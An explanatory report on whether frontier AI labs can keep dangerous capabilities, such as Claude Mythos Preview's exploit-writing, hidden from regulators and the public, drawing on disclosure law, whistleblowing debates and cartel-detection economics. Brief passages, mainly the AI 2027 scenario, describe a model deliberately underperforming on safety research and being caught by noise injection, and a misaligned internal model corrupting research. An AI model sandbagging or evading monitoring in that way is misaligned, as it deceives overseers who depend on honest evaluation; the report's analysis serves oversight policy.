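# Can Frontier AI Labs Keep Dangerous Capabilities Secret from Regulators and the Public?

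## What it means for a lab to hide a dangerous capability

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The labs learn what a new model can do before anyone else, and sometimes they discover that it can do something dangerous. Could a lab keep such a finding secret, and for how long? Would someone inside reveal it? These questions concern both AI and the much older problem of how organisations keep secrets.

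Lawmakers have needed a more precise test for a frontier model than "most capable". *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines one as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the looser "most capable" sense. Its examples from March 2025 included models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, so the problem of secrecy extends beyond the handful of firms based in California.

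A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Most large labs have written down where they think the danger begins. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists "capability thresholds" as the first element the policies share. These are points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. California counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage.

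Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is an example of a model with a dangerous capability. It finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, and writes exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could do both in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. They had the model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete exploit the next morning.

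### Why the lab knows first

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so someone had to discover it, and the company's own staff were the ones in a position to do so.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a document describing its abilities and risks, gives the order of events. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. On February 24 it gave staff an early version to use. Testing revealed the leap in hacking ability, and outside groups, including government organisations, ran their own tests. On April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model, the company published its findings and offered a small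 number of partners access for defensive work, but did not release the model to the public.

Labs have kept other models internal for longer. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, a precedent cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally stay inside the companies for months before release.

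Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list AI research, producing training data, safety testing and maintaining the lab's core infrastructure as examples. Unlike a released model, an internal model has no users outside the lab who might notice what it can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them.

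The gap between discovering a capability and releasing it may be growing or becoming permanent. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the labs were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. The interview study found similar expectations in a small sample. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants also said that commercial pressure, a culture of boasting, and leaks by insiders work against secrecy.

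### Not knowing, telling only the government, delaying, concealing

Suppose the public learns in June that a model could do something dangerous in January. The five-month gap alone proves very little about whether the lab hid the capability, because it could have arisen in four quite different ways.

A lab may fail to disclose a dangerous capability because it doesn't know about it, which is not the same as hiding it. Tests can miss an ability, particularly one that only appears once someone connects the model to the right tools or gives it enough attempts. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits to oversights, discovered late in the evaluation, that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do, and says it is not confident it has found every problem of this sort. But a lab can also be ignorant because it skipped a test whose result it feared, and an outsider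 would struggle to distinguish that from an honest oversight. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

A lab may also know about a dangerous capability and tell the government but not the public. In late March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. On April 10, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had given those warnings at least a month earlier, which would be before the public had heard of the model. OpenAI did something similar in June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House was able to preview the abilities of the company's next model before its release.

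A third possibility is that the lab knew and had a reason to wait. When Carlini and colleagues described what Mythos Preview had found, more than 99 percent of the flaws still had no patch, and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. So they published only cryptographic hashes of the documents containing the details. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document's contents but lets anyone check, once the document is published, that it matches. They also set a limit of 90 plus 45 days after reporting a flaw to the affected developer, when they are to publish the documents. This is about as good as a delay can be, because it has a stated reason and an end date. Without those, outsiders cannot tell a delay from a secret until it is over.

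A lab can delay a model's release without hiding its concerns about the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing parts of its work on an unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public example of a lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

The remaining case is concealment, where the lab knows of a capability or an incident and knowingly withholds it from someone with a right or a strong interest to know. The lab might lie, for example by stating publicly that a model cannot do something it did in internal tests. Omission would probably be more common, and it is harder to judge because it depends on what the lab was obliged to disclose and to whom. For example, a lab could send a regulator a summary of its risk assessments in which every sentence is true but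 the one alarming result is left out.

Concealment in this sense need not be illegal. If a lab has only a weak duty to disclose, it can stay silent about something the public badly needs to know without breaking any rule. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". An analysis by the California State Assembly highlights the letter's complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks.

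One capability can also pass through several of these conditions in turn. Anthropic at first didn't know how well Mythos Preview could hack, then briefed officials privately, then announced the capability publicly while withholding the details. Another lab could start the same way but stop disclosing partway through. Outsiders would not see when a justified delay became concealment, and perhaps nobody inside the lab would notice either.

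### Regulators and the public

Whether a lab can keep a secret depends on who it is keeping it from. A regulator can have a legal right to information and can promise to keep it confidential, so a lab gives up relatively little by telling one. The public usually has no such right, and anything it learns also reaches competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Because of this difference, Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish high-level or redacted summaries about internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside assessors.

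California's SB 53 already works roughly this way. Large developers send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets a transparency report on a new model only when the lab deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the lab doesn't trigger a report. Labs may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

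A dangerous capability could therefore be well known to a few officials and unknown to everyone else, with the lab in full compliance. Telling the regulator may be enough if the aim of disclosure is to let someone with authority step in. But it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know what kind of attack is coming, or voters who want a say in whether a company should build such things at all. In the Mythos affair, the company had briefed the government early, yet Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the most striking part was the reliance on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

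A lab may also inform some parts of the government and not others. Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US cyber defence agency, had no access to the model while some other agencies were using it. A lab can truthfully say it has informed the government even when the agency with the most use for the information has never tried the model.

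### A capability, an incident or a whole model

People also confuse three things that a lab might hide. The first is a capability, meaning something a model could do. The second is an incident, meaning something that has already happened, such as the theft of a model or its escape from its developer's control. The third is the model's existence.

Incidents are probably the hardest of these to hide, because they can leave evidence outside the lab. Mills attributes a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, to unreleased models, and a hacked company has its own records and reasons to disclose the attack. A capability that nobody has used leaves no victim and no trace outside the lab. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas the state learns of a capability in a purely internal model only through the periodic risk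 summaries.

Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos by accident. On March 26, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft named the model and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, so both became public at once. However, a model's existence can become public while its dangerous capabilities stay secret. By November 2026, it was public that Anthropic had an unreleased research version of Claude, since one of its mathematicians had used it to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders could infer little from the proof about what the same model could do to a power grid. A participant in the interview study described another arrangement, in which a lab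 keeps its strongest model and sells cheaper ones trained from it. Customers would then know the product well without knowing how strong the original model is.

### Why economists' work on cartels is relevant

The frontier AI industry is too young to have a long record of secrets kept and exposed. Economists do have such a record for cartels, groups of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Cartels are a useful comparison because in both cases the secret is profitable, several people have to know it, and the authority responsible for stopping it cannot see inside the firms. The European Union (2018) told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that cartels are by their nature often difficult to detect and investigate without the cooperation of those involved. Competition authorities adopted policies to get insiders to talk to address this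 problem, and researchers have had decades to measure whether these policies work. Labs differ from cartels in important ways, including that a lab can keep a secret without any rival's agreement, but the research on cartels at least provides data that can inform the question.

The main policy is leniency, which reduces or cancels punishment for the first wrongdoer to report. Under the European Commission's *Leniency* programme, which dates from 1996, the first cartel member to provide enough information to open an investigation pays no fine, and those who follow can get only partial reductions. In the United States, the first company or individual to report itself and cooperate can avoid prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI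 Systems* (2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European trucks cartel to which it belonged.

Defection here means that an insider or a member firm discloses the secret to an authority or to the public, as MAN did. Economists sometimes also use the word for a cartel member that quietly undercuts the agreed price, but that firm cheats its partners without revealing the secret. In an AI lab, the possible defectors are mostly individual insiders, meaning anyone with non-public knowledge of the lab's models, including contractors and outside testers.

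The detection rate is the chance that a secret still hidden at the start of a year is discovered during that year. If the rate is p every year, the share of secrets still hidden after n years is (1 − p)^n. At a hypothetical rate of 20 percent, about a third of secrets would stay hidden for five years, since 0.8^5 is roughly 0.33. The real rate is difficult to measure because nobody can count the secrets, such as cartels, that were never discovered.

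The incentives for individuals include whistleblower rewards and retaliation. A whistleblower reward is money paid to a person whose report leads to a penalty, usually a share of that penalty. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which counts dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as retaliation. Employees who hold shares in their lab can also lose them.

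## Four answers to the question and where they part

People who have considered whether a lab could hide a dangerous capability mostly give four answers. Some think the secret would leak, and others think it would hold long enough to matter. Some say it depends on how the law treats people who talk, and some think part of the secrecy is justified. Some people give more than one answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for three of them in *Lock down the labs*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*.

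### The secret would leak

Aschenbrenner started from the claim that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important technical secrets. He wrote that the labs did almost nothing to vet these people or to separate one team's work from another's, and that researchers talked at parties in San Francisco. The labs were probably already changing, though. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*), Karl Koch, who founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers, said the labs had become a lot more secretive than two or three years earlier.

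Staff who change jobs also take secrets with them. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and within days the news site The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which lists these moves, describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" whose companies invest in one another and hire from the same small pool. Even if a researcher takes no documents, the new employer can learn roughly what the old one has. Apple is suing OpenAI over a similar issue, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

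Reporters have sources at the labs too, including the two dozen or more behind Mills's story on unreleased models.

Leaks can also come through contractors and partners. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, yet Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who said the leak "was bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access.

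This is good evidence that labs leak, but much of it concerns secrets other than what a model can do. Aschenbrenner was worried about Chinese spies taking research methods and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). The Discord group got into a model that Anthropic had already announced, and the group revealed nothing about what the model could do. A rival that hears at a party what another lab's model can do has no obvious reason to tell a regulator. So a lab could leak constantly and still keep dangerous capabilities secret from regulators and the public.

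### The secret would hold long enough to matter

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for this view in April 2025 in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first lab that builds one to keep it secret for some months by default. He also expects the lab's leaders to try to extend that period while they use the system to build better ones, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a government shutdown.

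He guessed that labs typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. GPT-4's six-month wait fits that range, and the wait for Mythos Preview was probably shorter.

In reply to the headcount argument, Kokotajlo predicts that labs will divide their staff into sealed-off teams and AI will do more of the research, so a project will need fewer people than Dragonfly or Maven did. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven was its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Employees helped expose both. He thinks only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted.

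He also expects the lab to tell the White House, because that would make whistleblowers less of a threat to the project. One employee's warning might lead the government to shut the project down if the president knew nothing about it, but would look like treason if the president had already agreed that China must not get the technology. The White House could also help the lab tighten its security and discredit whoever had talked. It would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each of them might leak.

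Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, and largely succeeded, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. If that is the usual pattern, secrets can leak without the public finding out. Kokotajlo concedes that his argument fails if training an AGI requires millions of interactions with customers, which a lab could hardly conceal.

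*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines in more detail how a lab might keep its capabilities secret. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every important field. The post acknowledges that hundreds of people would struggle to keep a secret, that investors want to see products, and that satellites can photograph the data centres. But a lab whose researchers are mostly AI systems might not need to tell hundreds of people.

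A dictatorship can guard a weapons project by locking scientists in, interrogating them and reading everything they write, but this makes them much less productive. A lab with AI workers could impose most of these controls with little loss of productivity, because the AIs can't leave and their operators can monitor them completely and erase their memories. The lab could move its junior researchers to other projects, which would avoid a suspicious wave of departures, and use AI to watch the remaining staff for attempts to blow the whistle. It could fund itself by continuing to sell weaker models. The author still rates the scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

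The post also raises the problem of whether anyone would believe a leaker, which a headcount doesn't capture. People have heard so many inflated claims about AI that they might dismiss an employee who announced "our AI can now design bioweapons". Anthropic's own announcement of Mythos met similar doubt when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. One commenter on the post thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or a large batch of internal correspondence. That would be hard to gather on a computer the company may be monitoring.

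Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, though its argument doesn't depend on anyone intending to deceive. Research talent is a lab's scarcest resource, so a lab that uses its best model for research can automate some of that talent and pull ahead, out of sight of competitors and overseers. The most advanced systems will therefore exist first, and "maybe exclusively", behind closed doors. Apollo's main concerns are that a model with the wrong goals could corrupt its research and that a small group could accumulate power unnoticed. Labs might sometimes just say nothing rather than hide what they have, but outsiders would know equally little either way.

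*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo wrote with several others, includes a leak. In the forecast, a company called OpenBrain builds a model named Agent-4 in September 2027 and keeps it secret. An older model detects that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. The safety researchers circulate a memo and ask for a pause. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

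In October someone gives the memo to *The New York Times*. The public learns of Agent-4 for the first time, and of test results showing extreme bioweapons capabilities. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments realise that the Americans had been showing them obsolete models. The White House puts government employees on a joint committee to oversee the company, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

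Even a leading proponent of the view that labs can keep secrets wrote a story in which the secret leaks about a month after the memo. But in the story Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a month of secrecy covers roughly four years of progress at the old pace. The leak also doesn't determine the outcome, since the story has one ending in which the company races on and another in which it slows down. The scenario is useful mainly for showing that "long enough to matter" depends on how fast the technology is moving. It isn't evidence that leaks happen this way.

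Some evidence from outside AI suggests that firms can keep valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their advantage. He thought labs could do the same, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. But a trading strategy is easier to keep secret than a dangerous capability, because it doesn't trouble anyone's conscience.

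### It depends on the rules

Whether insiders talk may depend less on how many there are than on what happens to them if they do. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, holds this view. So do the current and former lab employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, including Kokotajlo, and some American legislators from both parties.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, argue that employees are much better placed than any regulator to notice a risk, because the technology changes quickly and few outsiders understand it or the companies' culture. They cite a 2018 law review article's figures that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries and internal audits uncover 16.5 percent. These figures cover only discovered fraud, so they show that insiders are a good source compared with auditors but don't measure how much fraud both miss.

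Ganz and Koch argue that existing law gives these employees little reason to speak up. Many statutes protect only people who report a violation of the law, and often no law yet covers the danger an AI researcher has seen. Employers can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was doing their job, not whistleblowing. An employee who loses their job may also lose shares and, if foreign, a visa.

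Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House version. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, supports AI whistleblower laws, arguing that they impose little burden, are easy to enforce and might pass. According to the institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California's SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier AI bill that the governor had vetoed.

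Koch's own conversations with insiders suggest that fear is only part of the problem. A senior member of a lab's safety staff told his group that the difficulty of judging a risk's seriousness was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. The group also surveyed lab employees. According to a summary by Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, about half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and none were confident that regulators would understand it. A law against retaliation wouldn't remove either doubt. Ganz and Koch seem to recognise this, since they call the expectation that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing and want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts and firm deadlines.

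Labenz had been in this position himself in late 2022, when he was one of about two dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave them a version that it expected to refuse harmful requests, but they easily got around its safeguards. He considered going to the press but worried that a story would only attract more money to AI. After consulting friends who worked on AI safety, he went to a member of OpenAI's board, who did not seem well informed about the model. OpenAI then removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had discussed the matter with outsiders. His case shows that at least some people will speak up without the protection Koch wants. But he told only a board member and a few friends, and the public learned nothing at the time.

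### Some secrecy is right

Full disclosure of a dangerous capability can help the people most likely to misuse it. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers withheld the details of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Some officials want even more restraint. *The New York Times* reported in December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into weaknesses in cryptography after their models found some. On this view, only the government should have the details of an attack, at least until someone has fixed the flaw.

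Aschenbrenner wanted to extend this kind of protection to the labs' main research secrets and model weights, treating them like the blueprints of a new bomber. He recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not use the results. Most of them refused at first, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

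Aschenbrenner's proposed security measures include constant monitoring of staff, strict separation of teams and the threat of prison for leaking. They are meant to stop spies, but they would work just as well against an employee who wanted to warn Congress. This is probably the sharpest conflict between those who want more security at the labs and those who want more whistleblowing. A legal exception for reports to the authorities would resolve only part of it, because the employee would still have to gather evidence under surveillance.

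The answers conflict less over who should receive a report. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. They advise against seeking protection for public disclosures in the United States, because such protection would have no precedent there.

Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy for another reason. He thought announcing milestones would set off a race, and that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win it. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to examine the case for their safety, while the weights are kept secure from terrorists. This would probably work for most capabilities, since people can learn that a model can break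 into common software without learning how.

### The objection to waiting for a volunteer

Advocates of outside auditing accept that much of what happens in a lab must stay confidential, so they want independent experts to check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving these experts deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the labs' claims about safety. They want the audits to include models that a lab uses only internally. They argue that the public can't rely on companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing more documents wouldn't be enough because outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret them.

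This is a criticism of relying either on leaks or on better protection for whistleblowers. Both depend on someone choosing to come forward, at a time that suits them and usually at some personal sacrifice. An auditor with a right of access doesn't have to wait for that. The proposal's weakness is that part of it can't be done yet. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and say the top two aren't yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out that a lab had deceived them in some important way.

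The two camps are closer than they sound. Auditors would interview staff, so they too would depend on what insiders are willing to tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?*, another interview with Koch, presents whistleblowing as a backstop for when oversight fails, which implies that there should be some oversight.

### Questions that evidence could answer

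Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much the public is entitled to know, but most of it is about facts.

- How long do secrets like these last? A capability that a lab hides for six months and then loses control of would fit both "secrets leak" and "secrets hold long enough to matter". A detection rate would be more informative than either slogan.
- Do incentives change that? If a government offers leniency or a reward to whoever reports first, do secrets come out that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or do people mostly report what was about to emerge anyway?
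- Does a lab resemble a cartel? In particular, does anyone who shares a lab's secret stand to gain by reporting it first, as a cartel member does under leniency?
- What moves an individual? Among employees who have discovered serious wrongdoing, researchers can compare those who reported it with those who kept quiet, and see how much fear, money, conscience and the expectation of being ignored each contributed.
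- Is there a legal hook? For a given capability, which law would a lab break by saying nothing, and what could an agency do with a report about it?
- Does disclosure come before the harm? When insiders have spoken up in the past, did the information reach someone who could act on it in time, or did it mostly help to explain the damage afterwards?

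## How long cartels stay hidden and how often they are caught

Cartels that authorities uncover have usually been running for years. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) covers 645 international cartels that faced legal action between 1990 and 2010. They had lasted 82 months on average, or nearly seven years. The median was 57 months, because a few very long-running cartels pulled the average up.

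These figures cover only cartels that were discovered, and nobody can count the rest. Connor also gathered the published estimates and expert opinions on how likely a cartel is to be detected. Most fall between 10 and 33 percent, and many repeat or build on a single estimate from 1991.

### A yearly rate from durations alone

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, produced that estimate from dates alone. They worked out how long each of 184 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 1988 had lasted. Detection is probably quick if most of the cartels that authorities catch are young, and it must be slow if many are decades old.

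To turn this intuition into a number they used a birth-and-death process, a kind of model that biologists use for animal populations. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a study published by Spain's competition authority, explain how it works:

1. New cartels form at random, at a steady average pace.
2. Every existing cartel runs the same risk of ending at each moment, whatever its age. Call this rate λ.
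3. A cartel ends only when the authority detects it, so its duration is also the time that detection took.
4. Durations then follow an exponential distribution. The share of cartels that last longer than t years is e^(−λt), and the average duration is 1/λ.
5. The best estimate of λ is the value that makes the observed durations most probable. For n cartels that lasted S years in total, this probability is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λS), which is highest when λ = n/S. So the estimated rate is one divided by the average duration.

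The full formula also depends on when cartels began to form, which nobody knows, but Bryant and Eckard got practically the same answer with any date before 1930.

Case records were often vague about when a cartel began, so each cartel has a long and a short estimate of its duration. The long estimates average 7.3 years and the short ones 5.2 years, which imply that cartels end at a rate (λ) of 0.137 or 0.192 a year. The chance that a cartel ends within a year is 1 − e^(−λ), or about 13 percent using the long estimates and 17 percent using the short ones.

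The second step makes the boldest assumption, that a cartel in its tenth year is as likely to end in the next twelve months as one that has just formed. The rate could instead rise with age as evidence accumulates, or fall as the members get better at hiding. Galano and García Oré (2026) tested this in *Probability of Cartel Detection* by fitting a more flexible distribution to data on 44 Peruvian cartels. In that distribution, a shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate and anything lower means a falling one. They estimated 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.03, so a constant rate is only just compatible with their data. The rate would also appear to fall if some cartels were easier to catch than others, because those would be caught first.

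Bryant and Eckard said that the yearly probability of a cartel being caught was "at most" 13 to 17 percent. They reasoned that a cartel that authorities catch typically lasts no longer than one they never catch, so the rate for all cartels is probably lower. The figure is also best treated as an upper limit because the model counts every cartel's end as a detection, even though cartels also fall apart on their own. Investigators also date a cartel's start from the oldest evidence they can find, so many cartels are older than the records show, which is another reason the true rate may be lower.

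### The same method in Europe and Peru

Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the method to cartels that the European Commission had convicted and got almost the same answer as Bryant and Eckard. García-Verdugo and colleagues made an estimate for Spain, and one of those colleagues, Merino Troncoso (2020), made another on his own in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities*. Galano and García Oré's figure for Peru is the highest.

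| Study | Cartels | Average duration | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184, United States, 1961–1988 | 5.2 to 7.3 years | 13 to 17% |
| Combe and colleagues | 86, European Union, 1969–2007 | 7.5 to 7.8 years | 12.9 to 13.3% |
| Merino Troncoso | about 115, Spain, 2011–2016 | 5.6 to 7.7 years | 13 to 18% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | 70, Spain, 2011–2018 | 9.4 years | 10.7% |
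| Galano and García Oré | 44, Peru, 1992–2024 | 3.5 years | 25% |

The Spanish figure of 10.7 percent is the yearly rate λ, while the Peruvian figure of 25 percent is the chance that a cartel ends within a year, 1 − e^(−λ). Converted to the Peruvian measure, the Spanish figure would be about 10 percent, so the difference between the two measures hardly matters.

More importantly, the method uses only duration. Peru's high figure means that the cartels its authority punished were short-lived, and Galano and García Oré warn against taking it as evidence that the authority was good at finding cartels. When they split their sample by legal regime, the estimate was 61 percent a year under Peru's first competition law and 17 percent under its successor, even though firms applied for leniency only under the second. One possible explanation is that leniency helped the authority uncover older, more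 stable cartels. If so, better detection would have raised the average duration and lowered the estimated detection rate.

The estimated rate also depends on the choice of cases and dates. The two Spanish studies cover overlapping years in the same country, yet one puts the rate at 10.7 percent and the other at up to 18 percent. In Merino Troncoso's sample, using the shortest plausible durations instead of the longest raises the estimate from 13 to 18 percent.

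### Counting repeat offenders

These estimates all share a method, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *A tip of the iceberg* (Ormosi 2011) uses a different method, capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist marks 100 fish from a lake and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught are marked, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked, and the lake holds about 500.

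Ormosi treated firms as the fish and the European Commission as the biologist. His data covered 110 cartel cases from 1984 to 2005, involving 492 firms, 94 of which the Commission caught more than once. For each year, his model includes the chance that a firm remains catchable and the chance that the Commission catches a catchable firm. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991, the firm must have been catchable in 1991 but escaped. Gaps like this show how often the Commission misses catchable firms.

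The estimated yearly chance of catching a cartel was under 20 percent in all but three years and often under 10 percent. It peaked in 1993 and again in 1998, so a single constant rate is at best an average of higher and lower years.

Ormosi also regards his figures as an upper limit, because they concern firms that the Commission has caught at least once, and firms that it never catches are presumably harder to catch. However, a firm that temporarily stops colluding still counts as catchable in his model, so his estimates could be lower than the true chance of catching a firm in an active cartel.

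Ormosi sums up his result as showing that less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, which is easy to misread because the figure is a yearly rate. A 15 percent chance of discovery each year adds up to 56 percent over five years, so authorities could eventually find most cartels. They could also find very few, if most cartels break up early.

### What brings cartels to an end

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines why cartels end, using 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. According to Connor, these cartels had lasted 97 months on average. The paper separates "death by antitrust", where the authorities stepped in, from "natural death", where the members cheated or quarrelled or a new competitor entered the market. It then estimates what raised or lowered a surviving cartel's yearly risk of each.

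Some cartels broke up for internal reasons. The third of the cartels that compensated members whose sales differed from their agreed share were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, as were those with a member close to bankruptcy.

The risk of a cartel ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995. Until then, even the strictest authorities had assumed international cartels were mostly beyond their reach. Levenstein and Suslow trace the change to an insider, Mark Whitacre of the food company Archer Daniels Midland, who helped the FBI break up a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. This suggests that detection rates depend heavily on whether anyone is looking and whether an insider helps them.

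Connor's larger collection shows less change in how long cartels last. Authorities worldwide were finding five or six times as many international cartels a year by the end of the 2000s as in the early 1990s, but the median duration had hardly fallen. Both findings can be right, because when authorities start looking harder, they also catch old cartels they had previously missed, which keeps the average age high for a while.

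Every cartel in Levenstein and Suslow's sample led to a conviction, including those that had collapsed on their own. The sample omits cartels that collapsed without leaving evidence, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all cartels the authorities break up.

### When discovered cartels mislead

Selection bias is the error of judging all secrets by those that came out, and economists disagreed about how it affects estimates of how long cartels last. Bryant and Eckard suspected that discovered cartels are shorter-lived than undiscovered ones. Levenstein and Suslow suspected the opposite, because a cartel that lasts only a few months may end before anyone notices it. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, worked out when each view would be right.

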